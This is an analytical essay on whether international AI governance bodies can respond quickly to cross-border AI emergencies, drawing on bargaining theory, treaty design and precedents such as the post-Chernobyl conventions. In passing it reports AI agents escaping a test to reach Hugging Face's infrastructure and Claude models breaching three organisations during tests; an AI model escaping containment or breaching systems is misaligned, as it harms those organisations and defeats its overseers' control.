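# Can government-led AI multilateralism respond quickly to AI threats?

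## What government-led AI cooperation is and how its speed can be judged

Government-led AI cooperation is joint work by states on the benefits and dangers of artificial intelligence. It takes the form of summits, declarations, a few treaties, United Nations bodies and, since September 2026, a planned line of contact between Washington and Beijing. The UN was already discussing autonomous weapons in 2013, and ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, debated AI in 2016. Activity picked up in 2023, when attention turned to frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models, and people all over the world use them, so a failure in one can affect several countries at once. This is the usual argument for governments to work together as well as act within their own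 countries.

Critics reply that governments take years to agree on anything, while the dangers may develop in weeks. They are in effect asking which international body could act, and how soon, if an AI system caused a cross-border emergency this week.

Global Business Outlook's *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency* defines such an emergency as an extraordinary event, arising from the development, use or malfunction of AI, that risks severe harm across borders and exceeds what any single country can handle. The definition includes cases where people only suspect that AI is involved. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that no international body has the job of coordinating a response. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House paper from March, considered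 the UN, the OECD, the EU, the G20 and other groupings, and judged that none yet looked well suited to handling a global AI crisis. The United States and China have since agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, but it covers only those two countries. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements had not made clear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. So no international body could act this week on a mandate of its own. In the first hours, the response would most likely fall to the company that ran the system and whichever governments it chose to contact.

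### Forms of cooperation

The political scientist John Ruggie gave the classic definition of multilateralism as three or more states coordinating their relations under general principles of proper conduct. This covers both the UN and a group of seven states. It is too broad for judging speed, because the number of governments that have to agree may be what slows a response.

In a narrower sense, multilateral cooperation is open in principle to all states, or to all members of a broad organisation, under common rules. One example is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva for two days in July 2026, as Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) reported. Minilateral cooperation is limited to a small group of states, chosen for their capacity or shared interest. The G7's Hiroshima Process, which produced a code of conduct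 for developers of advanced AI in 2023, started as minilateral, but the label fits less well now that 54 states have joined its wider Friends Group. A bilateral channel is a standing line of contact between two governments. The main AI example is the one that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on in September, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described as a channel for handling AI-related incidents.

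Agreements differ in legal force as well as membership. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and only after it enters into force, which usually requires a set number of ratifications. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is a treaty that the Council's 46 member states drafted with non-members such as the United States, Japan and Australia. Soft law consists of declarations, codes and principles that states or companies endorse without being legally bound. Examples include the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 participants supported at the first AI safety summit in 2023, and a recommendation on AI ethics that all 193 UNESCO members adopted in 2021.

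Soft law and small groups are usually thought to be the fastest options. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expected treaties to be out of reach for many AI issues in the short and medium term, and suggested that narrow coalitions could move faster than bodies with broad membership. That is plausible, but it was an expectation about institutional design, and the paper gave no timings.

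*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes how the current forums came about. The OECD, UNESCO, the Council of Europe, the G7 and the UN General Assembly added AI to their existing agendas. Governments also set up new frameworks only for AI, such as the series of AI summits. These usually began with a few like-minded states and took in others later. Fourteen states and the EU launched one of these frameworks, the Global Partnership on AI, in 2020. It grew to 29 members but had problems with its budget and unclear mandate, and in 2024 it moved closer to the OECD.

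Most of these forums invite companies, academics and campaign groups, but Natorski finds that states keep the decisive role at each stage, from setting the agenda through negotiation to implementation. In the Council of Europe talks, governments held the most sensitive part behind closed doors at the request of the United States. This matters for speed because outsiders can supply warnings and drafts, but an agreement still has to wait for governments.

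### How much time a threat allows

An incident that is already unfolding leaves hours or days to respond. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The urgent work in such a case is to stop the activity and tell everyone affected what is happening. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. To give that assurance, the two governments need a phone line with an informed official at each end.

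When a company builds a model with a dangerous new capability that has not yet caused harm, such as exploiting software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, governments have weeks or months to respond. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues that releasing such a model changes the threat before there is any offence or incident to report. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* summarises his paper, which proposes measures including confidential notice to a regulator, a risk assessment and restricted access. Regulators and AI security institutes, the state-backed technical bodies that test advanced models, are the natural choice to handle this.

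An AI race between companies and states lasts for years. Each continues because the others do, and they lack a restraint that all of them accept and can verify. A hotline doesn't provide one, but a treaty that takes three years to negotiate might, if the race is still open by then. The same body can therefore suit one kind of threat and be useless against another, so calling it slow means little unless the critic specifies the kind of threat.

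The time available to respond to slower threats depends on how quickly AI improves. One widely used measure is the "time horizon" from METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the full series since 2019. Later estimates are a little slower. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires success in 80% of attempts, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gave roughly four months.

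If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. The UN's Global Dialogue next meets in May 2027, ten months after its Geneva meeting, and on that trend models would by then handle tasks almost six times as long. Over a two-year negotiation, the length would double six times, growing 64-fold. Scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules and institutions meant to govern it.

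These figures come mostly from self-contained software tasks, which are tidier than most real jobs, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the leading models had reached that level by May. Doubling the length of the tasks a model can complete does not make it twice as dangerous. The figures support the concern that rules will be written for models that are out of date by the time negotiators sign them, but they don't show how quickly an emergency would spread.

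### Five steps and the response lag

A response to any of these threats has five steps: somebody detects the problem, somebody notifies the governments concerned, experts assess how serious it is, officials decide what to do, and somebody acts, for instance by shutting a model down or repairing the flaw it exploited. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) explains that Chinese authorities divide emergencies into four phases (prevention, warning, response and recovery) and are extending this scheme to advanced AI. The five steps correspond roughly to the warning and response phases, when time is pressing.

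Much of the delay can arise before any diplomat learns of an AI incident. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination and applied them to ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert, and three for neither. The exercise showed that such criteria work only if someone holds the relevant data and the terms have agreed definitions.

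Existing laws mostly require incidents to be reported only after they cause harm. Under the EU's AI Act, nearly every category of "serious incident" requires that harm has already occurred. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) must be reported only if it results in death, injury or property damage. By contrast, the World Health Organization's rules require a state to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues tested their own framework in a desk exercise, using incidents they had chosen, so their results show where rules can miss an event but don't estimate how many days are lost.

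Response lag is the number of days from a stated starting event to a given government step, and it can vary greatly with the starting event chosen. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported Anthropic's 30 July disclosure of breaches during tests going back to April. If a government had opened an inquiry on 3 August, its lag would be four days from the disclosure but more than three months from the first breach. The shorter figure measures the government's own reaction, while the longer one also includes the time before the company noticed the breaches and made them public. Both measures are legitimate, but lags can be compared only when they are counted from the same kind of event.

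Judging speed also requires choosing the end point carefully. Trump and Xi agreed on their incident channel in September, but a working line with named officials and a shared understanding of what counts as an incident is a later step. Governments will appear much quicker if we measure the time to an announcement rather than to a working arrangement.

### What makes a body credible

A short lag in one case may be luck. A body is credible if its information, skills, authority and members' willingness to act give grounds to expect that it will act in time. The US-China channel is much stronger on some of these than on others.

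The most obvious gap in a channel between governments is information, because governments can share only what they know. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian daily Delo, no US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The voluntary accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadlines and does not require companies to inform regulators.

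On skills, the same article puts the main US testing centre's yearly budget at $15 million and its British counterpart's at almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one. In China, many of the best technical experts work in private institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models. The Chinese state has ample authority over its companies, but that authority is split among several ministries and agencies. In the US, the task force now designing reporting arrangements is not a regulator.

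Willingness is harder to judge. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official had said, ahead of this month's leaders' summit in Miami, that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The two positions are compatible if the administration objects to standing institutions but not to talks, though talks without an institution behind them depend heavily on the mood of two leaders.

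### Three positions on slowness

One explanation is that intergovernmental work is inherently slow. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg interviews Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who repeats a common criticism that the UN takes up an issue only once member states have enough consensus. She thinks AI is an exception because UN discussion of autonomous weapons began so early. But that early start did not bring an early decision, and more than a decade later the effort to negotiate a binding treaty on those weapons has just suffered a setback. Wilkinson and colleagues add that seeking consensus tends to weaken texts. If this explanation is right, responses should be slow even where governments badly wanted to act, and the remedy would be to work in smaller groups or agree on powers beforehand.

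Others hold that governments are slow by choice and can act quickly when they want to. Wilkinson and colleagues also supply much of the case for this view. They blame the deadlock on the United States and China putting national advantage first, and they expect a crisis to shorten decisions and weaken vetoes. President Trump has openly declared that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If this view is right, the speed of the same institutions should vary widely as political will changes. But the view can explain any response after the event, because will can be inferred from how quickly governments acted. Testing it requires signs of willingness that predate the response, such as money, staff or public commitments.

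The remaining position is that speed matters less than legitimacy and reach. At a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to draw up, within a year, a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, a report of the meeting by the Romanian outlet Mediafax, also cites a UN official's count of about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. A fast alert system among rich states would leave many governments with nobody to receive an alert. Just Security, a law and policy site, defends international forums on related grounds, arguing that dialogue alone solves nothing but that a collective response is impossible without trusted channels.

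This last argument is weak for an incident measured in hours, when any competent responder is better than a representative one that arrives too late. It is much stronger over the long term, when a rule has to hold in places that had no part in writing it. Its strength depends largely on whether the states left out of a quick arrangement could undermine it by hosting a system that others had shut down or by ignoring a warning.

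## Theoretical arguments for why agreement among governments takes time

If intergovernmental work is inherently slow, something in how states reach agreement must delay them even when they want to act. Theorists have proposed some causes that apply to any law about a fast-moving technology, and others that arise only because no authority above states can settle their differences. The remedies also differ, since a clause that makes a treaty easy to update helps when rules become outdated quickly, but not when a government is holding out for better terms.

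### The pacing problem

The legal scholar Gary Marchant helped to popularise the idea of a pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the law. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on the problem. Marchant's own chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), describes two forms of the gap. Some problems are handled with outdated rules, and others have no meaningful oversight. He attributed the gap both to exponential improvement in fields such as computing and DNA sequencing and to legislatures, agencies and courts becoming slower to react over recent decades.

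One of his examples is American air-pollution law. Congress tied its clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard and did not provide for changes to that standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. Enforcing the original requirements after an update would have been absurd.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Existing rules can also become outdated. Some use the amount of computing power that went into training a model to decide which precautions its developer must take. Developers can now also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, so a threshold based on training may miss some capable models.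 Technical standards can take years too. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, complained that the four to five years it took to develop an international standard on AI risk management was far too long, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

In a speech at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, said that diplomats think in years but AI crises unfold in milliseconds. She cited the "flash crash" of 2010, when US markets plunged and recovered within minutes. The example is limited evidence that diplomacy is too slow, because no committee, however efficient, could negotiate during a crash that lasts minutes. The response would have to rely on what people had agreed and rehearsed beforehand. Tang drew much the same conclusion and called for a standing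 network of technical contacts, which she thought would need technical trust but not political alignment.

Governments' views may also change while they negotiate. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* gives the EU's AI Act as an example. The act began as technical legislation about a consumer market. Once AI became politically prominent, economic and security concerns entered the negotiations, and ministers and heads of government took over from the officials who had struck the earlier compromises. The act almost failed. Leicht expects the same to happen in international talks that start with deepfakes or copyright and end with strategic power. This troubles me more than the simple comparison of speeds, because delay can cause further delay.

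Much of the reply comes from Marchant's own list of remedies, which includes laws that expire on a set date, compulsory reviews, quicker rule-making and regulation by broad principles. In the same volume, Kenneth Abbott proposed an international version, in which states would agree on a framework convention and leave institutions under it to coordinate the details. A broad duty, such as keeping a model under human control, doesn't become obsolete when training methods change. However, it is less clear what such a duty requires, and companies get considerable discretion in applying it.

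Governments that rush may also settle on the wrong rule. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* cites David Collingridge's observation that a technology is easiest to control early, when people know too little about its harms to justify slowing it down. By the time the harms are clear, control has become expensive and slow. But the pacing problem affects a single parliament as much as the UN, so it can't explain why governments take longer together than alone.

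### Consensus and the least willing state

Many international bodies decide by consensus, which usually means they act only if no member objects. Gould (2016) found that the practice spread abruptly from 1990 and that more than 40% of the international organisations sampled used it by 2012.

A calculation shows why the number of members might matter. Suppose that each state has a 95% chance of accepting a draft and decides independently of the others. The chance that nine states all accept is 0.95 to the power of nine, or 63%. For all 193 members of the UN, the chance is about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. To give the larger group the same 63% chance, each member would have to be 99.8% likely to accept.

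But states don't decide independently. Governments follow their allies and regional groups, and drafters sound out likely objectors and change the text before the decision. If the 193 states formed nine blocs, each voting as one, the chance would be 63% again. A government may also let a text pass because it doesn't want to be the only one blocking it. UNESCO's unanimous recommendation on AI ethics would have been close to impossible if each member had decided independently. The calculation is therefore a poor guide to whether a large body will agree, but it does suggest how much consultation and redrafting agreement may take. That work probably depends more on the number of blocs than on the number of states.

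Redrafting also affects what a text contains. In 1980 the political scientist Arild Underdal formulated the "law of the least ambitious program", which holds that governments can do no more together than the least enthusiastic of them will accept. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) traces the law to three assumptions: a decision needs the consent of every state it applies to, each state judges proposals by their expected consequences, and each cares only about its own gains and losses.

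If five governments were negotiating a deadline for reporting dangerous AI incidents, one might want reports within a day, while the others would accept nothing stricter than three, seven, 30 and 90 days respectively. All five could agree on 90 days immediately, or four of them could spend months trying to persuade the fifth to accept a shorter deadline. Underdal's law is about how ambitious an agreement is, not how quickly governments reach it, but it implies that negotiators have to choose between accepting a weak text now and seeking a stronger one later.

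The law has exceptions. Underdal himself later limited it to "pivotal" parties, those that an agreement can't do without. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change entered into force even though the United States had rejected it. Side payments can also help. Hovi and Sprinz describe how Britain resisted an EU directive on large combustion plants under a unanimity rule. It gave way after other members compensated its former allies, which left it isolated. EU talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled under unanimity, but an ambitious agreement became possible once members could decide by majority.

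Majority voting would prevent a single government from vetoing a decision, but governments are reluctant to use it. In a database of environmental agreements that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus made up 47% of the formal decision rules and 79% of the rules that governments followed in practice. Governments apparently often seek consensus even where they could vote, perhaps because an outvoted government can refuse to cooperate.

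Once a rule is in place, the state that favours it most can veto its repeal. When the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, any permanent member could have blocked them, but afterwards any permanent member could also block lifting them. This would protect an emergency measure on AI from being dropped too soon, but it would also protect a bad one. Fritz Scharpf described a related problem, the "joint decision trap", in which existing policies fit less well as circumstances change, but members cannot replace them while even one member still prefers them. A body that needs unanimity may therefore be slow both to write a rule about AI and to correct it.

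### Holding out for better terms

Two governments can both want an agreement and still delay it because they disagree about the terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides the problem into two phases. States first bargain over the terms, and then each has to keep to them despite the temptation to cheat. Earlier theorists had stressed that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, since the threat of future retaliation deters cheating. Fearon accepted this but noticed that the same expectation can make bargaining harder. When a deal will last longer, its terms matter more, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones.

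He modelled the bargaining as a war of attrition. There are two possible deals. Each state prefers a different one, but both prefer either deal to none. Each state waits, at a cost, until one gives in. Let V be the total gain to a state from getting its preferred terms instead of the other side's, and let c be each state's monthly cost of delay.

A state is willing to wait a little longer if the expected gain is at least as large as the cost. In the kind of equilibrium where delay occurs, the two are equal, so the monthly rate at which the rival concedes, multiplied by the gain from its concession (V), equals the monthly cost of waiting (c). Each side therefore concedes at a rate of c/V a month. Either concession ends the dispute, so the combined rate is 2c/V and the expected delay is V/(2c) months.

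Suppose the preferred terms are worth one unit a month and the deal will run for 12 months. If future gains are not discounted, V is 12. The table shows the expected delay for this case and three variations.

| Situation | V | c | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 12 | 1 | 6 months |
| A crisis makes waiting four times as costly | 12 | 4 | About six weeks |
| The deal will last twice as long | 24 | 1 | 12 months |
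| A crisis makes waiting four times as costly and doubles the stakes | 24 | 4 | 3 months |

Individual disputes would vary widely around these averages. In the starting case, about one in seven would still be unresolved after a year.

The last row qualifies the Chatham House expectation that a crisis would shorten decisions. An AI disaster would make waiting more harmful, but it might also convince both sides that the first rules will determine who leads the field for years. A crisis speeds up agreement only if the harm from waiting rises by a larger proportion than the value of winning.

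Fearon illustrates his argument with trade talks. In the Kennedy Round, negotiators made the key concessions in 1967, just before the US government's authority from Congress to negotiate ran out. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass three times while each waited for the other to back down on farm subsidies. Governments usually settle short-lived matters faster, such as a joint intervention in currency markets or a common statement on a hostage crisis. These examples fit his argument, but he does not present them as an extensive test. He also acknowledges other reasons for long negotiations, including technical complexity, scientific disagreement and the time leaders need to build support at home.

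The model's main weakness is that it allows only two deals. Real negotiators can settle on terms in between, and in models where they can do so and fully know each other's interests, they typically agree at once. Fearon admits that theory gives no clear answer when they lack this knowledge. Delay can persist in that case, because a government can show that it needs better terms by holding out.

When more than two states negotiate, they face a further pressure to settle, because the others may go ahead without a state that holds out. When talks with Britain over the Single European Act stalled, France and Germany made this threat by raising the prospect of a free trade area between themselves. The threat puts little pressure on a state that the others need, such as the United States or China in an agreement on frontier models.

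The pacing problem can also ease the bargaining problem. If negotiators expect AI rules to be obsolete within two years, the terms are worth less and they have less reason to fight over them, so a temporary agreement should be quicker to reach than a permanent one. This holds only if both sides believe the agreement is temporary. Fearon notes that earlier bargains tend to become reference points for later ones, so a government might fight hard over a two-year text because it expects the same terms to be renewed.

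### What governments don't know

Private companies hold much of the information that negotiators need. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers keep much of what they know about their models' training data, safety problems and internal test results to themselves. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than the ones they release, so diplomats may be negotiating limits on systems that neither side has examined. Companies could tell them more, but Just Security observes that international organisations are badly suited to having private firms participate directly, and often strongly oppose it.

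Uncertainty about other governments can also delay agreement. In a second version of Fearon's model, each state knows how much delay hurts itself but not how much it hurts its rival. The state that loses less by waiting holds out longer and tends to get the terms it wants. Every state therefore has an incentive to look as though delay doesn't hurt it. Since any state can claim this, it can only convince its rival by continuing to hold out, which delays agreement further.

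The most serious difficulty is verification. If neither government could detect cheating in time to respond, neither would expect the other to keep to the terms, so they would have little reason to bargain hard over them. Fearon predicts that governments in this position will discuss how to monitor each other, sign vague agreements, or not bargain at all.

His main example is nuclear arms control. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections because it expected the Americans to use them for spying. The two sides spent six years negotiating a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and disagreed mainly about how many inspections there would be and how inspectors would carry them out. In 1963 they settled for a limited ban, which needed no inspectors because each side could easily tell whether the other had resumed testing in the atmosphere. Reconnaissance satellites later made it possible to bargain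 over missiles, and the two sides then argued about what each would give up.

Satellites can't photograph a training run the way they photographed missile sites. Leicht expects that verifying limits on AI will require outside access to model weights and training processes, or to the institutions that oversee them, as well as checks on where computing hardware goes. He says researchers have made progress on the technical methods, but not on making them acceptable to governments that distrust each other and increasingly see their leading models as strategic assets. If he is right, Fearon's argument implies that we should expect many vague declarations about AI. But governments with little interest in real limits would sign the same declarations, so we can't tell from the declarations which explanation is correct.

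The test ban also suggests that governments could start with commitments that need little inspection. A promise to warn another government about escaped AI agents might qualify, because the other government may be able to see the agents' activity anyway, and the one giving the warning has its own reason to prevent a misunderstanding. The warning may be doubted, since a government that had launched a deliberate attack would also call it an accident. It is more believable if it arrives before the other government has noticed anything and includes details that help to stop the agents.

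### Unequal need

So far I have assumed that every government would gain from an agreement, but Leicht doubts that the United States would. It produces most frontier models and controls much of the supply chain for the chips they run on. It could mostly rely on its own state and federal institutions to change how American companies build or release AI. It might want other countries to help with matters such as manufacturing, export controls or military bases, rather than to add more AI regulation. A treaty would therefore restrict the United States and give it little in return.

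Other governments can do little to change this calculation. In Leicht's view, a proposal led by China would fail without equally strong American backing, and states that supported it would risk losing access to American chips and models. Middle powers lack the leverage and expertise to constrain the United States and China, which may suspect them of trying to catch up. Just Security likewise concludes that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it.

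In the model above, the expected delay is longer when one state needs a deal less than the other. If the monthly loss from delay stays at 1 for one state but falls to 0.2 for the other, the expected delay in the starting case rises from six months to ten. The model assumes that both states would gain from a deal. A government that would gain nothing has no reason to sign, so its refusal isn't slow bargaining. Leicht's argument thus supports the view that governments are slow by choice, and President Trump's rejection of global rules at Shenzhen is consistent with that view.

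The argument is strongest for American companies operating under American law and weaker for dangers from elsewhere, because Washington can't order a Chinese developer to shut down a model or recall a model whose weights people abroad have already downloaded. Leicht recognises this and expects governments to cooperate after events have brought their interests together, for example because AI misuse threatens several states or an arms race has become too expensive. He cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, signed once Britain could no longer afford to build more warships and the United States had little need of them. He also cites the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one risk from one country and won Chinese and Russian support, but did not last.

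He advises writing narrow proposals in advance, in parts that leaders can adopt separately at an emergency meeting. He also wants governments beyond the leading AI powers to be better informed before a crisis. The US-China incident channel fits his forecast fairly well, since it is narrow and came after the July attack on Hugging Face, but it is only one case.

### Ways to shorten the process

Governments can avoid some of these delays by choosing a less formal kind of agreement. The political scientists Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal have studied informal intergovernmental organisations, such as the G7, whose members meet regularly and share expectations but have no founding treaty or independent secretariat. Without a treaty, parliaments have nothing to ratify, and members can change course quickly in a crisis. But their commitments are weaker, and there is no permanent staff to carry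 them out.

Informal agreements avoid the wait between signature and entry into force, but governments still have to bargain before they sign. The bargaining may be shorter, since a government has less reason to hold out over terms it can later ignore. But because governments can ignore the terms, a fast informal agreement may achieve little.

Governments can also make a treaty easier to change. Barbara Koremenos, whose work Fearon cites, has studied agreements with built-in renegotiation. Some treaties let members amend particular parts by majority vote. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the convention on trade in endangered species, whose members can change its main lists of protected species by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The International Whaling Commission needs three-quarters of the votes to amend its detailed regulations. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting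 chemicals also has a fast adjustment procedure.

An AI treaty could copy this design. The main text would require members to report serious incidents, and an annex that members could amend by majority would list what counts as a serious incident. This would solve much of the pacing problem once the treaty exists, but it might make the original negotiation harder, because a state that could later be outvoted has more to lose by joining. Fearon similarly argues that a regime may be harder to set up the stronger states expect it to be. Some agreements reassure members by letting them opt out of decisions they dislike, but an amendment may accomplish very little if the state that opts out hosts the leading AI companies.

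Slow consent might be worth having if it leads governments to keep their promises. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, whom Fearon quotes, thought it inconceivable that foreign ministries would put so much time into preparing and negotiating treaties unless they expected to be bound by them. If so, a rushed AI treaty might fail when it became hard to keep. States do generally comply with treaties, but George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom suggested that this is because governments mostly sign agreements that require little of them. On that account, years of talks could produce an AI treaty that everyone keeps because it changes almost nothing. We can't tell which account is true from high compliance alone, since states choose what to sign.

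We can use this theory to predict which changes should lengthen or shorten negotiations, but not how long an agreement on AI would take. The six months in the starting case came from numbers I chose to make the arithmetic easy, and nobody has measured V or c for an AI agreement. Fearon found it hard to measure how much leaders value the future, and made only rough comparisons based on how long they expected agreements to last. The models also leave out delays that have nothing to do with strategy, such as elections, translation and waiting for the next scheduled meeting.

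## How fast governments have acted together in other fields

Theory can suggest what makes a negotiation take longer, but it can't predict how many months one will take. Some figures are available from other fields, where governments have already had to respond together to wars, accidents, shortages and epidemics.

### Response times in peace operations

In *Keep Friends Close, but Colleagues Closer*, the political scientist Heidi Hardt (2013) measured how long four regional organisations took to start 70 peace operations between 1991 and 2009. She counted from the date the UN Security Council passed a resolution or the host government formally asked for help until the operation began on the ground. The African Union took 3.84 months on average, the Organization of American States 4.28 and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe 4.49. The European Union had the most money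 of the four but was the slowest, averaging 6.17 months.

Hardt interviewed 50 ambassadors from the committees that made these decisions and concluded that personal ties explained much of the difference. About half of the time, ambassadors made their first phone call after a crisis to a trusted colleague from another country rather than their own capital. About 91% thought that their friendships with other ambassadors mattered significantly, and 85% said that their most important negotiations took place outside formal meetings. The EU's committee met every other day on average, so its members had little time or desire to socialize with each other. Cyprus held up the committee's plan for a naval mission against pirates because it involved cooperation with NATO. A friendship between the Cypriot representative and an eastern European colleague helped them find a version that Cyprus could accept.

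The mechanism is plausible, but four averages are weak evidence for it. EU ambassadors reported 5.4 informal contacts a week and AU ambassadors 6.6, a small difference to explain more than two months of delay. The difference between the EU's average and the others is also significant only at the 8% level, not the usual 5%. Hardt's book *Time to React* develops the argument using 61 operations. The Global Observatory's review, *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times* (2014), objects that she did not control for the type of operation, and governments presumably find it easier to approve a few civilian advisers than an armed force. The reviewer also questions whether speed is always good, since soldiers who arrive quickly but without rifles may be little help.

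*Only as fast as its troop contributors* offers a different explanation, based on 28 UN peacekeeping operations between 1991 and 2015. Countries deployed faster if they depended on the UN's payments for troops, if the conflict was causing them trouble, or if their parliaments had no say over sending soldiers abroad. Better friendships among ambassadors would not change any of these factors. Both explanations may be right, since the first mostly concerns how governments agree on a mission and the second how quickly they send troops for it.

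*Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2024) recommends separately timing how long an organisation takes to recognise a crisis, decide what to do and carry out its decision. Hardt's single figure combines the last two stages and leaves out the first. Her sample also includes only operations that took place, so an organisation that argued for a year and then sent nobody has no response time to record. The averages therefore make these organisations look faster than they are.

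A response that took the average four months would be too slow to help against AI agents loose in another country's networks. Hardt's explanation is more relevant to AI than the response times she measured. The ambassadors she studied sat on standing committees and met their colleagues several times a week, whereas the US and China have not said publicly who will staff their AI incident channel. If she is right, it would help if those officials met well before the first alert.

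### The nuclear conventions after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and fallout spread across Europe. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. At a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in September, one delegate complained that the delay had made it harder for other countries to protect their people, according to the IAEA record.

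Governments responded to the Chernobyl accident with two treaties, one requiring states to report nuclear accidents and the other setting out how they can ask for and offer help. According to the drafting record, the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the agency's board called for a drafting group on 21 May, less than a month after the accident. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July and had agreed on both texts by 15 August. The agency's members adopted them on 26 September, exactly five months after the explosion. The Los Angeles Times (1986) called this an unusually short time.

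The experts took much of the material for the treaties from voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and on mutual assistance, which the IAEA had drawn up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. The duty to report was also narrow. It covers accidents at listed kinds of facility, including any reactor, that release or are likely to release radioactive material which could cross a border and affect safety in another state. The state responsible must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, where and when. It must then promptly supply details such as the probable cause, the amount released and the weather. Each state names a contact point to send and receive these warnings.

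Several clauses made the treaty easy to accept. States could refuse compulsory settlement of disputes, and reporting accidents involving nuclear weapons was voluntary. After other governments objected to this exemption, the five nuclear-armed powers of the time promised to report weapons accidents that were likely to affect a neighbour. The convention would enter into force 30 days after just three states had consented. It became binding on 27 October, so three states must have consented almost as soon as it opened for signature. Most countries with nuclear power stations had said they would follow it in the meantime.

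Binding the states that mattered most took longer. According to an IAEA status list, the Soviet Union ratified on 23 December 1986 and became bound on 24 January 1987, almost nine months after the explosion. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* shows that Algeria signed in 1987 but became bound only in 2004. The convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

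The treaties' record since then is mixed, and they have had few tests because serious accidents are rare. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, IAEA experts criticised Japan for never having implemented the agency's convention on emergencies, according to *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima*. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up high levels of the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106, but the duty to report had little effect because no country admitted to an accident. Russia set up an international commission to investigate, but it failed to identify the source, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

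Governments took much longer to agree on how to run reactors safely than on how to warn each other about accidents. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which deals with the causes of accidents, in June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996. Many of the same governments negotiated both agreements through the International Atomic Energy Agency with Chernobyl in mind, but the safety convention took about 20 times as long to agree.

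### Oil shortages and money laundering

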